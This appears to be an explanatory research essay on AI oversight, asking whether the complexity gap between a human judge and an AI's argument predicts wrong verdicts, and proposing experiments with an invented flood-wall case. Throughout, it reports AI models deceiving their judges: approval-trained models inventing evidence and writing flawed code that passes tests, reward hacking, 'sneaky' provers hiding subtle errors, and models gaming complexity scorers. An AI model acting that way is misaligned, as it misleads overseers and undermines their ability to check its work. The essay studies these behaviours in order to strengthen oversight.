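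On reading questions, the trained model picked out or invented evidence for wrong answers and sometimes used subtle errors about cause and effect. On programming tasks, it wrote code that was harder to read, and its partly wrong programs still passed all the tests the evaluators had written. Some of these tactics exploit a lack of information or time. A faulty causal argument comes closer to exploiting a gap in reasoning, but the evaluators' levels of reasoning are unknown, so the result doesn't show that complexity misled them. It does show that rewarding a model for approval can lead it to deceive its judges, even if nobody designed it to.

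This is also why the advantage of debate might be greater in training than in a single session. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) tested debate in training with AI judges. One model proposed a solution, a second criticised it, and the first replied before the judge decided. Compared with ordinary training on an AI judge's ratings, this reduced *reward hacking*, where a model earns high ratings without doing the task properly. No one has yet tested whether people could provide the same protection against arguments above their own level.

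### What does a 400-point gap mean?

Engels and colleagues take a different approach and predict success from the ratings of the two sides. They treat oversight as a game between a *Guard*, the overseer, and a *Houdini*, the system trying to get past it. They played many models against each other and gave each one a separate Elo rating for each role. The chance that the Guard wins is

$$P=\frac{1}{1+10^{(E_H-E_G)/400}}$$

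where E_G and E_H are the two ratings. This is the Rasch model in different units, with 400 Elo points equal to about 2.3 Rasch units. Equal ratings give a 50% chance, and a Guard who is 400 points behind has a chance of about 9%.

For debate, however, Engels and colleagues estimate a success rate of 51.7% at a gap of 400 points. The two figures differ because these 400 points are on another scale, a general rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the chatbot answers they prefer. In debates, models with higher general ratings were better judges but no better at misleading the judge, perhaps because each debater faced an equally strong opponent. The estimate also assumes *nested* oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which oversees the next, using whatever number of steps works best.

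A judge who guesses is right half the time, so a success rate of 51.7% is still very low. The estimates for the other three games were between 9.4% and 13.5%, but guessing almost never wins those games, so the difference doesn't show that debate is much safer. The players were also all language models, not people. They were at most 274 points apart, so the figure for a 400-point gap extends the fitted lines beyond the data.

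An Elo gap includes everything that affects who wins, such as knowledge, persuasiveness, attention and the ability to hide a flaw. It is calculated from wins and losses, so it measures success directly, whereas nobody has shown that a complexity gap predicts wrong verdicts. But determining who won requires questions with known answers, which are scarce where oversight matters most. Because the general rating comes from people's votes, training a model to win approval could also raise its rating without making it more capable.

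An Elo gap is also the same for every argument between the same two players, and it doesn't explain why the judge loses. If the councillor lost ten out of ten debates, her rating wouldn't show whether she needed more facts, more time or a diagram of how houses and floods affect each other. A complexity score could in principle identify the one argument in ten that she is likely to oversimplify, before she votes and without anyone knowing the right answer. The score would miss a thousand-step argument with one false step, but debates lost to such arguments would count towards the Elo gap.

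## Would a complexity score predict judges' errors better than simpler measures?

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have scored both AI arguments and the people judging them on a developmental scale. Xiao and colleagues came closest by rating people and language models on one Kegan test, but none of those people judged a model's argument. So nobody knows whether a complexity gap predicts wrong verdicts, or whether it predicts them better than a simpler measure such as word count. An experiment could test both with existing methods, though writing the arguments would be the hardest part.

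### Arguments that differ only in complexity

The experiment needs questions with known answers, and the councillor's decision doesn't have one, so the questions can be about an invented town. Suppose a river floods a district of 100 houses once every ten years on average, and each flood does £20,000 of damage to every house. The damage averages £200,000 a year. A wall would reduce the floods to one every fifty years and the average damage to £40,000 a year. But if people then build 500 more houses there because insurance is cheap, the average rises to £240,000, which is more than it was without the wall.

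Judges would read a fact sheet with the figures they need, then an argument that the wall will raise or lower the average damage. In half the cases, the fact sheet would also list a council ban on new building in the district. The ban makes the order 11 argument about new houses wrong, even though its wording stays the same. An order 10 argument that rarer floods mean less damage would be right only with the ban. Judges therefore couldn't do well just by trusting whichever kind of argument sounded more sophisticated.

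Matching arguments of different orders is harder, because a system of ideas usually takes more words to explain than a single link. The writer could lengthen the order 10 arguments by adding links of the same kind, which add only horizontal complexity, and use the same list of words for every version. Trained raters who didn't know the intended orders would then score the arguments.

Language models could write the drafts. *Automated Generation of Complexity-Validated Decision Scenarios Using Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the intended level of complexity accounted for 58.7% of the variance in the measured complexity of AI-written scenarios. That is a large effect, though for task complexity rather than developmental orders. About two-fifths of the variance was within levels, so researchers should use each text's measured score instead of its intended level.

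Matching arguments this closely would show whether complexity itself affects judges' errors, but not whether it predicts them better than length does, because length would barely vary. To compare the two predictors, the researchers would need a second set of arguments that AI systems write freely, so that length, wording and complexity vary as they do in practice.

Before seeing any arguments, the judges would write several answers to problems of this kind without AI tools, and raters would score the answers. Researchers would have to recruit widely, because a group with a narrow range of orders would produce few large gaps. Xiao and colleagues' sample had a narrow range. At least two raters agreed on the stage of 75 volunteers, and none of those 75 was at stage 2 or stage 5.

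After each argument, the judge would say whether its conclusion is true, give a confidence between 50% and 100%, and then answer a restatement question, such as what the argument implies if only 50 new houses go up. The restatement question comes last because answering it first might make people read more carefully. If accuracy fell as the gap grew but confidence didn't, the judges would probably be simplifying the arguments without noticing, as the councillor did. Another group would get only the fact sheet, to show how well people do without any argument.

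### An equation for correct verdicts

Let *P* be the probability that judge *i* gives the correct verdict in case *j*, where a case is one argument together with one fact sheet. A logistic model would be

$$\ln\frac{P_{ij}}{1-P_{ij}}=\beta_0+\beta_1G_{ij}+\beta_2L_j+\beta_3R_j+\beta_4K_{ij}+\beta_5T_j+\beta_6(G_{ij}\times T_j)+u_i+v_j$$

The left side is the *log-odds* of a correct verdict, which is 0 at a probability of 50% and about 0.85 at 70%.

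| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| β₀ | Log-odds when every other term is zero |
| G | Complexity gap, in orders |
| L | Length of the argument |
| R | Readability of the argument |
| K | The judge's score on a short quiz about the subject |
| T | 1 if the argument's conclusion is true, 0 if it is false |
| G × T | Lets the gap have a different effect on true and false conclusions |
| u | How good this judge is in general, apart from the measures above |
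| v | How easy this case is for everyone, apart from the measures above |

The equation needs the interaction of gap and truth because a larger gap may make judges more likely to accept both true and false conclusions. Suppose judges reject 70% of false conclusions and accept 70% of true ones at a gap of 0, but at a gap of 1 they are more impressed, so they reject only 55% of the false conclusions and accept 85% of the true ones. With equal numbers of each, accuracy is 70% at both gaps, and an equation without the interaction would show no effect of the gap. With the interaction included, β₁ is about −0.65 and β₆ about 1.53, so each additional order lowers the log-odds of a correct judgment by 0.65 for false conclusions and raises them by 0.88 for true ones. If a larger gap merely confused judges, accuracy would fall for both kinds of conclusion and β₆ would be near zero.

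Most of a good AI system's conclusions may be true. If 90% were, the same judges' overall accuracy would rise from 70% to 82% as the gap went from 0 to 1, even though they would accept 45% of the false conclusions instead of 30%. Researchers who counted only total errors would therefore conclude that a large gap helps judges. They would need about 160 independent verdicts at each gap to have an 80% chance of detecting the fall in accuracy on false conclusions from 70% to 55%. They would actually need more, because verdicts from the same judge or on the same argument are not independent.

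The gap could also predict errors only because complex arguments mislead everybody equally, or because people with higher scores have more education and judge everything better. If the gap itself matters, accuracy should start to fall at different orders for different people. Someone who reasons at order 10 should begin to have trouble at order 11, and someone who reasons at order 11 should begin to at order 12. Researchers could test this by entering the two scores separately in a statistical model and letting the effect of the argument's score depend on the judge's.

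The equation should include an interaction with truth for length and for readability, as it does for the gap, since long or elegant arguments might persuade people too. Otherwise, the gap might predict errors better only because it had an extra term. Researchers should test whether adding the gap improves predictions for judges and questions they did not use to fit the equation.

A similar equation could test measurement invariance. Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues, in *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning*, predicted correct exam answers from overall ability, whether a person or a chatbot was answering, and the interaction of the two. The method flagged 10 of the 22 questions on a chemistry test. On one of them, 92% of the students' answers were right but only 48% of the chatbots'. To check for false alarms, they reran the analysis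 50 times for each exam with random samples of students in place of the chatbots.

The debate experiment could include arguments by people and by AI systems, and its statistical model could include a term for the type of author. If judges were less accurate on AI arguments at the same measured gap, the complexity score might mean something different for the two types of author. But the AI arguments might also be more misleading for reasons unrelated to complexity, so the result would justify further investigation but wouldn't prove that the scale is faulty.

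### How much error can the gap tolerate?

Researchers often describe the precision of developmental scores in thirds of an order. If one third is the standard error of each score, and the errors are independent, then the standard error of the gap is

$$\sqrt{\left(\tfrac13\right)^2+\left(\tfrac13\right)^2}\approx0.47$$

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, so a measured gap of 1.0 is compatible with a true gap from about 0.1 to 1.9. If one third is already a 95% margin, the standard error of each score is only 0.17 and the interval is narrower.

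| Meaning of "one third of an order" | Standard error of the gap | 95% interval for a measured gap of 1.0 | Smallest measured gap clearly above zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard error | 0.47 | 0.1 to 1.9 | 0.92 |
| 95% margin | 0.24 | 0.5 to 1.5 | 0.47 |

"A third of an order" is therefore ambiguous unless the writer says which reading they mean. The agreement between Dawson's raters implies standard errors of 0.24 to 0.43, which fall between the two readings.

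Errors in the scores also make the gap's effect look smaller than it is. Suppose the true gaps in the experiment have a standard deviation of 0.7. If one third is each score's standard error, about 69% of the variance in the measured gaps comes from true differences, and an effect of −0.65 would appear as roughly −0.45. If it is the 95% margin, the effect would appear as about −0.58.

A computer can count words without error, whereas the complexity gap is measured with noise. Since complex arguments also tend to be longer, some of the gap's effect would show up as an effect of length. Length could then predict errors better than complexity in the equation even if complexity were what misled people. An overseer choosing a practical measure would still have reason to prefer length, because the only complexity score available would be the noisy one. But the result would mislead a researcher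 asking why people make mistakes.

More raters would solve only part of this problem. If nine people scored each argument and made independent mistakes, the standard error of the argument's score would fall from 0.33 to 0.11. The gap's standard error would still be 0.35, mostly because of error in the judge's score. To reduce that error, the researchers would need more writing from each judge.

### Length and readability

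Length is easy to measure and could plausibly predict judges' errors as well as a complexity score would. *Who Judges the Judge?* (2025) reports that AI judges checking whether answers were faithful to their sources did worse as the answers got longer. Human judges may well do worse on longer texts too, since they have more to check and remember.

The company MetaMetrics already sells a measure of something like a complexity gap for reading. Its Lexile system scores readers and texts on one scale. MetaMetrics claims of its own product that a person who reads at 1000L has a 75% chance of correctly answering a general comprehension question about a 1000L text. This claim links the difference between the two scores to a success rate. The fairest simpler measure to compare with the complexity score would therefore be the difference between the judge's reading score and the text's score, rather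 than the text's readability alone.

Understanding what a text says is not enough to judge whether it is true, though. Like word-based scoring programs, readability measures would probably underrate the complexity of the plainly worded order 12 argument about engineers and planners. A developmental score could improve on readability measures in predicting judges' errors on such arguments. If people judged these arguments as accurately as other easy reading, there would be little reason to pay for trained raters.

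### Testing the judge directly

The obvious way to measure how well people judge is to give them questions with known answers and count their mistakes. Checking whether their judgments are consistent can't replace this. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) makes this point about AI judges, noting that clustered errors can even raise a common measure of reliability.

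Past accuracy will probably predict a judge's average accuracy better than a developmental score can, because it measures accuracy directly. It is less informative about a particular argument. A judge who gets 70% of 100 questions right may be right 85% of the time on order 10 arguments and 55% of the time on order 11 arguments. Sorting the questions by complexity score could reveal this difference, but the estimate for each order would be less precise than the overall one. With 50 questions at each order, the 55% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way. Measuring past accuracy also requires questions with known answers, as do the Elo ratings in Engels and colleagues' oversight games.

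When known answers are scarce, researchers can plant errors themselves, so they know where the errors are. Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) did this in *EduPanel*, with 12 experts and an AI system that scores teaching videos from 1 to 5 on ten criteria. The experts first scored the videos alone, then saw the AI's scores and reasons. The researchers had moved some of the AI's scores by at least two points. They told the experts that the AI could be wrong, but not that they had changed any of its scores.

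The experts rated how much they agreed with each AI score, and their ratings separated 26 planted errors from 80 sound scores with an *AUC* of .77. This means they agreed less with a randomly chosen planted error than with a randomly chosen sound score about 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Real errors might be harder to detect, because Dong and colleagues excluded planted errors that an expert couldn't check from the video.

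The kind of error strongly affects whether judges catch it. *EngTrace* (2025) describes a test in which researchers planted 60 one-digit slips and 60 conceptual defects in worked engineering solutions. The conceptual defects misstated a rule or formula without changing any digit, and four AI judges labelled at most about a third of them as errors. A judge's success with planted slips may therefore be a poor predictor of how well they would catch a conceptual mistake.

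A developmental scale could help by classifying flaws according to the reasoning needed to find them. In the flood-wall argument, researchers could plant a figure that contradicts the fact sheet, a reversed link (the claim that cheap insurance discourages building), or a calculation that counts damage to new houses twice. Finding the wrong figure only requires comparing two numbers, while finding the reversed link should take order 10 reasoning and finding the double counting should take order 11.

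This may be the strongest test of the developmental account, because the flaw can change while the rest of the argument stays almost the same. People who reason at order 10 should catch the wrong figure and the reversed link but often miss the double counting. If people with higher scores had no larger advantage on the double counting than on the other two flaws, the account would be in doubt, even if the gap predicted errors well overall.

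Restatement tests require agreement about what an argument says, but not about whether its conclusion is true. Questions about a changed case are better than requests for a summary, which a judge could answer by copying phrases. But someone who understands the argument has to write and mark the questions, and the judge has to spend time answering them. A complexity score could help identify in advance which arguments are worth testing this way.

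Raters could also score the restatement itself. If a judge restated an order 11 argument as an order 10 list of drawbacks, the difference would measure the gap for that judge and that argument, without a separate interview. The score would also reflect what the judge can understand with the argument in front of them, not only what they can produce alone. But a very short restatement could score too low.

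### Scales for many kinds of demand

A single complexity score may be too narrow. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (*Nature*, 2026), Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues rate tasks on 18 scales, including logical reasoning, abstraction, social understanding and several kinds of knowledge. Each scale runs from 0 to 5 or more. They rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, according to *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026). An AI model's ability on a scale is roughly the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time, so ability and demand are in the same units and one can be subtracted from the other.

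Zhou and colleagues' simplest prediction method uses the Rasch formula to turn each difference into a probability of success. It then averages the results for all the scales, along with a measure of how hard the answer is to guess, giving more weight to low values. A model that lacks one necessary ability will usually fail, however strong its other abilities are.

A machine-learning method did better than this formula. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary of the work, reports that the method predicted with about 88% accuracy whether models such as GPT-4o would succeed on new tasks. GPT-4o got 71% of the questions right, so always predicting success would have been 71% accurate.

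Zhou and colleagues also tried simpler sets of predictors. The table shows the AUC, which here is the chance that a question the model got right had a higher predicted chance of success than one it got wrong.

| Predictors | Familiar kinds of question | Hardest test on unfamiliar questions |
|---|---|---|
| All the scales | .838 | .747 |
| All except volume, unusualness and guessability | .827 | .731 |
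| Volume, unusualness and guessability only | .742 | .644 |
| One overall rating of difficulty | .729 | .699 |
| Bloom's levels | .659 | .582 |

The full set of measures did best, but on familiar questions, volume, unusualness and guessability alone provided over 70% of its advantage over chance. On unfamiliar questions, one crude rating of difficulty provided about 80%. An elaborate measure may therefore add little to simpler ones, so the judging experiment should include a quick rating of how hard each argument looks among the measures it compares with the complexity score.

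Bloom's levels were the worst predictor. They rank educational goals from remembering facts to evaluating, so they look more like a single developmental ladder than the other predictors do. Their poor result counts only slightly against hierarchical complexity, because they describe what a task asks for, not how many levels of ideas it organises. The test-takers were also all AI models, and the chemistry test shows how much people and chatbots can differ in how hard they find the same question. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) argues that tests valid for both are possible in principle, but that experts need to construct them carefully.

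Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, have started to anchor the demand scales to people. They define a question's level as

$$L=-\log_B p$$

where *p* is the share of the world's population that would answer it correctly and *B* is a base that they estimate for each scale. With a base of 10, a question that one person in a hundred could answer is at level 2, and one that only one in a thousand could answer is at level 3. The human data come from tests such as PISA, the international survey of 15-year-olds. Since no test covers a representative sample of humanity, Romero and colleagues ask a language model to estimate how everyone else would have done. The levels depend partly on those estimates, and they describe populations, so an individual judge would still have to take a test.

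To use demand scales for oversight, researchers would have to rate the task of judging an argument, which may be easier or harder than answering the original question. Judging the flood-wall case might require little specialist knowledge, moderate logical reasoning and a good sense of which facts matter. A developmental score could be added as another scale, measuring how the argument's ideas are organised. It would be useful to the extent that it improved predictions already based on logical reasoning and abstraction. The improvement might be small, because those scales may measure much of the same thing.

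## What could oversight do with a complexity score?

Suppose the experiment shows that the complexity gap predicts wrong verdicts better than argument length or a quick difficulty rating does. An overseer could then use the gap to decide which arguments need a second judge, which judge to assign to each argument, and when to ask the AI for a simpler version. A laboratory could also report how often its judges face a large gap. Each use needs its own evidence, because a score can predict mistakes without helping anyone prevent them.

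### Flagging arguments and choosing judges

A flag helps only if the second judge does better than the first on the flagged arguments. Suppose first judges are right about 70% of all arguments and second judges about 80%. Sending 100 randomly chosen arguments to a second judge would then produce ten more correct verdicts. If first judges get 55 right out of 100 arguments with a large gap, and second judges get 78, the gain is 23, which is 13 more than random selection would produce. But if second judges get only 65 of them right, the gain is ten, the same as with random selection, even though the flagged arguments were harder.

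Research on combining human and AI judgments shows how hard it is to send each question to the right judge. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected judgments from 416 people on 3,957 questions, such as whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe. Groups of three people got 62.5% right by vote, and the model Claude Sonnet got 65.3%. The people were right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7% of the questions, so someone who always knew which to believe would have scored 78.0%. The researchers tried 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and judges. Even when they picked the best rule for each after seeing the results, the rules averaged 0.3 points worse than simply using the better source.

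Those rules relied on how confident the people and the models were. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, got a similar result with another model. Choosing by confidence added 0.4 points to the AI's accuracy, too little to distinguish from zero in a study of that size. On tasks about detecting deception, the model's confidence predicted its mistakes no better than chance. They recommend looking for other signals. Complexity might be one, since it doesn't require anyone to know when they are wrong, but it would have to beat random flagging in a similar test.

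A second judge should probably reach a verdict before seeing anyone else's. Without help, Shi's raters were right on 36.7% of the questions that Sonnet got wrong. Among raters who saw three candidate answers from Sonnet, the figure was 20.6%. (The researchers did not design this as a controlled comparison, so something else may explain part of the drop.)

Giving the complex arguments to the best judges helps only if their advantage over the other judges is larger on complex arguments than on simple ones, because somebody has to judge the simple ones too. Suppose Ana is right about 85% of order 10 arguments and 80% of order 11 arguments, and Ben is right about 80% and 60%. If Ana takes the order 11 arguments and Ben takes the order 10 arguments, they average 80%, compared with 72.5% if they swap. But if Ana scores 85% and 75% and Ben scores 75% and 65%, both arrangements average 75%. A test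 of matching judges to arguments would therefore have to count errors on all the arguments, including the simple ones.

It would also have to compare matching by complexity with matching by subject. In Xu's study, people were good at spotting signs of everyday fraud, while the model was better at noticing sabotage hidden in routine operations. A judge who has seen a lot of fraud may be more useful in fraud cases than one with a higher developmental score.

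Reporting how often judges face a large gap looks like the least demanding use, because nobody acts on a single score, but random error inflates the number of large gaps. If the true gaps average zero with a standard deviation of 0.7 of an order, about 8% of verdicts involve a gap of one order or more. A standard error of 0.47 in the measured gap would raise the reported share to 12%. If raters also scored machine text half an order too high, it would rise to 28%. A laboratory could correct for both errors if it had measured them, but it would need to remeasure the raters' bias for each new model, since a change in writing style could look like a change in the gap.

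To test whether asking for a simpler version helps judges, researchers could plant a flaw in a complex argument, have an AI simplify the argument, and see whether judges catch the flaw more often. If the simpler version keeps the conclusion but drops the flawed step, the complexity gap will shrink while judges approve more false conclusions.

### Splitting an argument into steps

One way to simplify an argument is to give each judge only one step. Ought, a research organisation, tested this in *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020). An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert supported the claim with subclaims, and each subclaim with short quotations. A second expert added quotations that undermined the argument. At least four people judged each step without seeing the rest, and a claim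 was accepted only if every step passed.

The results were modest. On 49 claims, 24 true and 25 false, the method was right 55% of the time when judges saw only the claim, 65% when they saw quotations, and 69% when they saw the full argument with subclaims. The difference between 65% and 69% could easily be due to chance. With the full argument, the method accepted 10 of the true claims and 1 of the false ones. Ought chose the cut-offs after seeing the data, and other reasonable cut-offs lowered the 69% to between 55% and 67%. Judges also disagreed widely about the same step.

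With one set of cut-offs, the method accepted nine false claims, and in eight of them judges had overlooked missing evidence. One claim was that a film reviewer was glad the film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. Judges thought this followed from the subclaims that the reviewer emphasised the film's politics and was excited that the film was spreading, but the reviewer was excited about its artistic treatment of history. The flaw was in how the subclaims fitted together. The opposing expert couldn't point it out because the rules allowed only quotations, and no quotation shows that something is missing.

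Ought suggested larger trees with simpler steps. That should reduce horizontal complexity, since each judge reads less, but the case against the flood wall shows where it may stop helping. The argument splits into four steps:

- The wall makes floods rarer.
- Where floods are rarer, insurance is cheaper.
- Cheaper insurance encourages people to build houses.
- The council's savings figure assumes that the number of houses stays the same.

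None of these takes more than order 10 reasoning, and four judges could each approve one. Someone still has to work out what the four together imply for the savings figure, which takes order 11 reasoning. Splitting this step would produce more links and another step to combine them.

A calculation can do some of the combining. For the invented town, a judge who reasons at order 10 can check that the average damage behind the wall is £240,000 a year with 600 houses. But the figure of £40,000 for 100 houses is also arithmetically correct, and knowing which figure to use is the order 11 step that the councillor missed.

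Later experiments used AI to split the questions. Xu and colleagues had a model break each question into about nine subtasks and send the ones it was unsure of to people. On the hardest questions, this raised accuracy by 25 points for questions about long stories and lowered it by 41.7 points for graduate-level science. Neither figure is precise, because there were only 122 questions across all the subjects. The method made no difference to detecting deception. For a conversation about gardening, the model produced subtasks about gardening and none about whether the AI in the conversation was behaving suspiciously. In Shi and colleagues' version, the model had already filled in 96% of the subtasks on one dataset, so people mostly reviewed its answers.

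The same difficulty affects evidence about AI safety. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes ten hypothetical research papers, each providing evidence that a new model is not secretly pursuing its own goals. If each paper had an independent 20% chance of being misleading, the chance that all ten were misleading would be about one in ten million. If all ten instead depended on one assumption with a 10% chance of being false, they could all be misleading 10% of the time. A reviewer who checked each paper separately would find nothing wrong with any of them. Bowkis and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, think existing oversight methods have no satisfactory way to recombine such evidence.

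### Training models to be easier to check

Another approach is to train the AI to write arguments that a weaker judge can check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) showed why this might be necessary in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*. They trained a model on school mathematics problems and rewarded only correct answers. The model got much better at mathematics, but it began solving each problem in several ways at once, and its solutions eventually became largely unintelligible. People who had 45 seconds to check each solution became slower and less accurate.

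They then trained two models against each other. In each round, a small model, the *verifier*, learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. A larger model, the *prover*, then earned rewards for convincing the verifier, with correct solutions in its "helpful" role and incorrect ones in its "sneaky" role. The next round's verifier learned from both kinds. Over several rounds, people became better at checking the helpful solutions, even though the training had used no human feedback on how clear they were. By the end, people could check them about as well as the original model's solutions, and far more of the answers were right.

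The training lowered accuracy. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports 60% for the trained prover, compared with 80% for the model trained only to get answers right. The training also produced a model skilled at deception. Its sneaky solutions at first contained several obvious mistakes, but later ones contained a single subtle mistake, such as a sentence turned into the wrong equation. People caught fewer of the later solutions, though this result comes from a pilot study with design flaws.

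The method worked when the verifier had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's computing power. Training became unstable when the verifier had only a ten-thousandth, and the verifier stopped getting harder to fool when the two had equal power. Kirchner and colleagues can't rule out that better settings would have fixed both problems, but they suspect that a verifier can be too weak for any explanation to help. If that is also true of people, some gaps would be too large for better writing to close.

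Kim and Lee tried to avoid the loss of accuracy by having one model solve the problem and a second, the *translator*, rewrite the solution so that a verifier can check it. The solver got 57.0% of problems right and the translator 56.9%, while a model trained in roughly the original way got 22.3%. Kim and Lee didn't test whether people found the translations easier to check. The translator must keep the solver's answer but may give different reasons for it. That is harmless in arithmetic, where any valid derivation will do, but a rewritten argument about a flood wall could keep the recommendation and omit the reason for doubting it.

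No one appears to have scored such solutions for hierarchical complexity, so it is unclear whether training lowers the order of an argument or just makes it shorter and tidier. All of this also depends on problems with known answers. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes a related approach, self-proving models, in which a fixed, hand-written program queries the model about each answer. This removes the risk that the checker has learned the wrong thing, but it works only for questions that such a program can settle.

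### Letting a program check the proof

In mathematics, a program can settle many questions. In a *proof assistant* such as Lean, the author writes the theorem and its proof as code, and a small trusted program called the kernel checks that every inference follows. *Asking the Right Question* (Miranda, 2026) gives the example of Fermat's Last Theorem, which is short but has a proof too long and intricate for most people to audit. If Lean accepts the proof, a person only has to check that the Lean version of the theorem means the same as the original, so the complexity gap between the reader and the proof no longer matters.

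*FrontierMath Erdős*, a set of 68 unsolved mathematical problems for AI systems, shows what this takes in practice. Adamczewski and Bloom explain that a program called Comparator accepts a proof only if it proves exactly the agreed statement, adds no assumptions, and passes a fresh check by the kernel. This defeats some forms of cheating, such as redefining a term so that the theorem becomes trivial. But Comparator can't check whether the agreed statement is the right one. Bloom, a mathematician, read each statement that their software had translated into Lean and checked that it matched the original problem.

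Small differences in a formal statement can make it false or trivially true. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) uses the theorem that every continuous function on a compact set (roughly, a closed and bounded one) reaches a maximum. The Lean version is false if it doesn't require the set to contain at least one point. If it says only that for every point there is some point where the function is at least as high, it is true of any function, since each point can be compared with itself. Lean accepts both as properly written statements, and would accept a proof of the second.

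This has already caused confusion over real results. In November 2025 an AI system called Aristotle produced a valid Lean proof for problem 124 on Bloom's website of Erdős problems. In an online discussion, *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (Nguyễn, Buzzard and Xue, 2025), Buzzard said that someone who knew the problem first needed to check the statement. Bloom then explained that Erdős had posed two versions and that the AI had solved the easier one. Rute (2025) recommends that mathematicians agree on files containing the exact statement of each open problem, but warns that those statements could be wrong too.

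AI systems are getting much better at writing the statements. *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) tested several systems on translating 227 university-level statements into Lean. Lean accepted 87.2% of the translations from a system that used GPT-5.2 with extra tools as well-formed, but only 57.7% also passed a check on their meaning. Human reviewers confirmed that most of the difference was due to real mistakes. The same check rejected a total of 54 translations by the newer GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, but a closer review found real mistakes in only four. However, these were textbook statements whose intended meaning was mostly clear.

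Miranda thinks that most of what people care about, including love, could in principle be expressed mathematically. Even if that is true, the difficulty would then be in understanding the statement being proved. A program could correctly prove that the flood wall reduces average damage if the number of houses stays fixed, and the councillor would be as misled as before. She would have a much shorter text to read, with the crucial assumption written out, but she would still need to understand why that assumption matters.

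### If models learn to score low

If a model is rewarded for low scores, it may learn to leave out whatever makes an argument complex. For example, "The wall would save £160,000 a year" is easy to follow but leaves out the new houses. If the scorer counts words, the model could lower its score by replacing abstract words with plain ones, without simplifying the reasoning.

Kirchner and colleagues tested their verifiers against this kind of pressure by training provers only to convince the verifier, whether or not the answer was right. They counted an attack as successful once fewer than 20% of the answers were correct. Verifiers a thousandth of the prover's size remained vulnerable until the fourth round of training. After the first round, no attack succeeded against verifiers ten times larger within the time allowed. A scorer can therefore become harder to fool, but these verifiers improved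 by training on deceptive solutions to problems with known answers, and nobody has a comparable supply of deceptively simple arguments.

The safest response is to keep the score out of training and use it only to decide how to handle an argument afterwards. Rewarding an opponent for pointing out omissions would also help, because an argument that left out the houses would then probably lose. Some pressure would remain. Bowkis and colleagues point out that training for human approval concentrates errors among those reviewers are least likely to catch. A developer who prefers models with small reported gaps would also be selecting for low scores, even without training on them.

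### Simple arguments that are wrong

A flag based on complexity won't pick out "The wall held last year, so it will hold every year", but a judge can catch that kind of mistake without help, so extra attention is arguably better spent elsewhere. The flag will also miss simple arguments that leave out facts and obfuscated arguments in which every step is simple, and judges may not catch these on their own. Ought's judges overlooked missing evidence in arguments of no more than a few steps.

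An overseer should therefore send a random sample of unflagged arguments to a second judge. If second judges found 10 wrong verdicts among 200 such arguments, the error rate among unflagged arguments would be about 5%, with a plausible range of 3% to 9%. If that rate were no lower than the rate among flagged arguments, the flag would be useless. The audit would still miss any error that both judges make.

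### Scorers that outsiders can't inspect

Lectica owns the dictionary behind its scoring program, so if a laboratory used the program to show that its oversight was sound, outsiders would have to take the result on trust. They could still learn a lot by submitting their own texts, such as pairs of arguments with the same structure but different vocabulary, and publishing the scores. They would need to repeat the tests after every update to the program.

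Keeping the scorer secret probably offers little protection against gaming, because a model can learn to raise or lower a score by trial and error. Kirchner's provers learned from the verifier's scores alone, without access to its internals. An open scorer that listed an argument's variables and links, then applied a published rule, would be easier to challenge when it made a mistake. That seems worth some loss of accuracy for decisions that affect people's jobs or public safety.

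### Fairness to the judges

Scoring judges also ranks people, and the ranking could easily be unfair. Education predicts complexity scores among adults, so a cut-off would exclude many people with less schooling. Someone writing in a second language may explain a complex idea in simple sentences and score too low. An experienced builder may judge arguments about walls very well but write about them badly. With a standard error of a third of an order, two people with the same ability could easily receive scores half an order apart.

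Much of this unfairness comes from giving each person a single number and using it everywhere. An overseer could instead ask restatement questions about each argument and offer help to anyone who gets them wrong. That would let the builder show what he knows, without leaving a permanent score on anyone's file. If a laboratory wants general scores, it could let judges see and contest them, and it could keep them out of decisions about pay and promotion.

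Excluding low scorers could also make oversight worse. In Xu and colleagues' study, individuals were right 43.5% of the time and majority votes 49.9%, so several ordinary judges may be a good substitute for one with a high score. Some judges also have a right to decide that doesn't depend on how they reason. The voters chose the councillor to weigh the town's interests, including how much risk to accept and who should pay for the wall. A large gap would be a good reason to have someone draw the objection on a whiteboard for her before the vote, but not to give her vote to somebody else.
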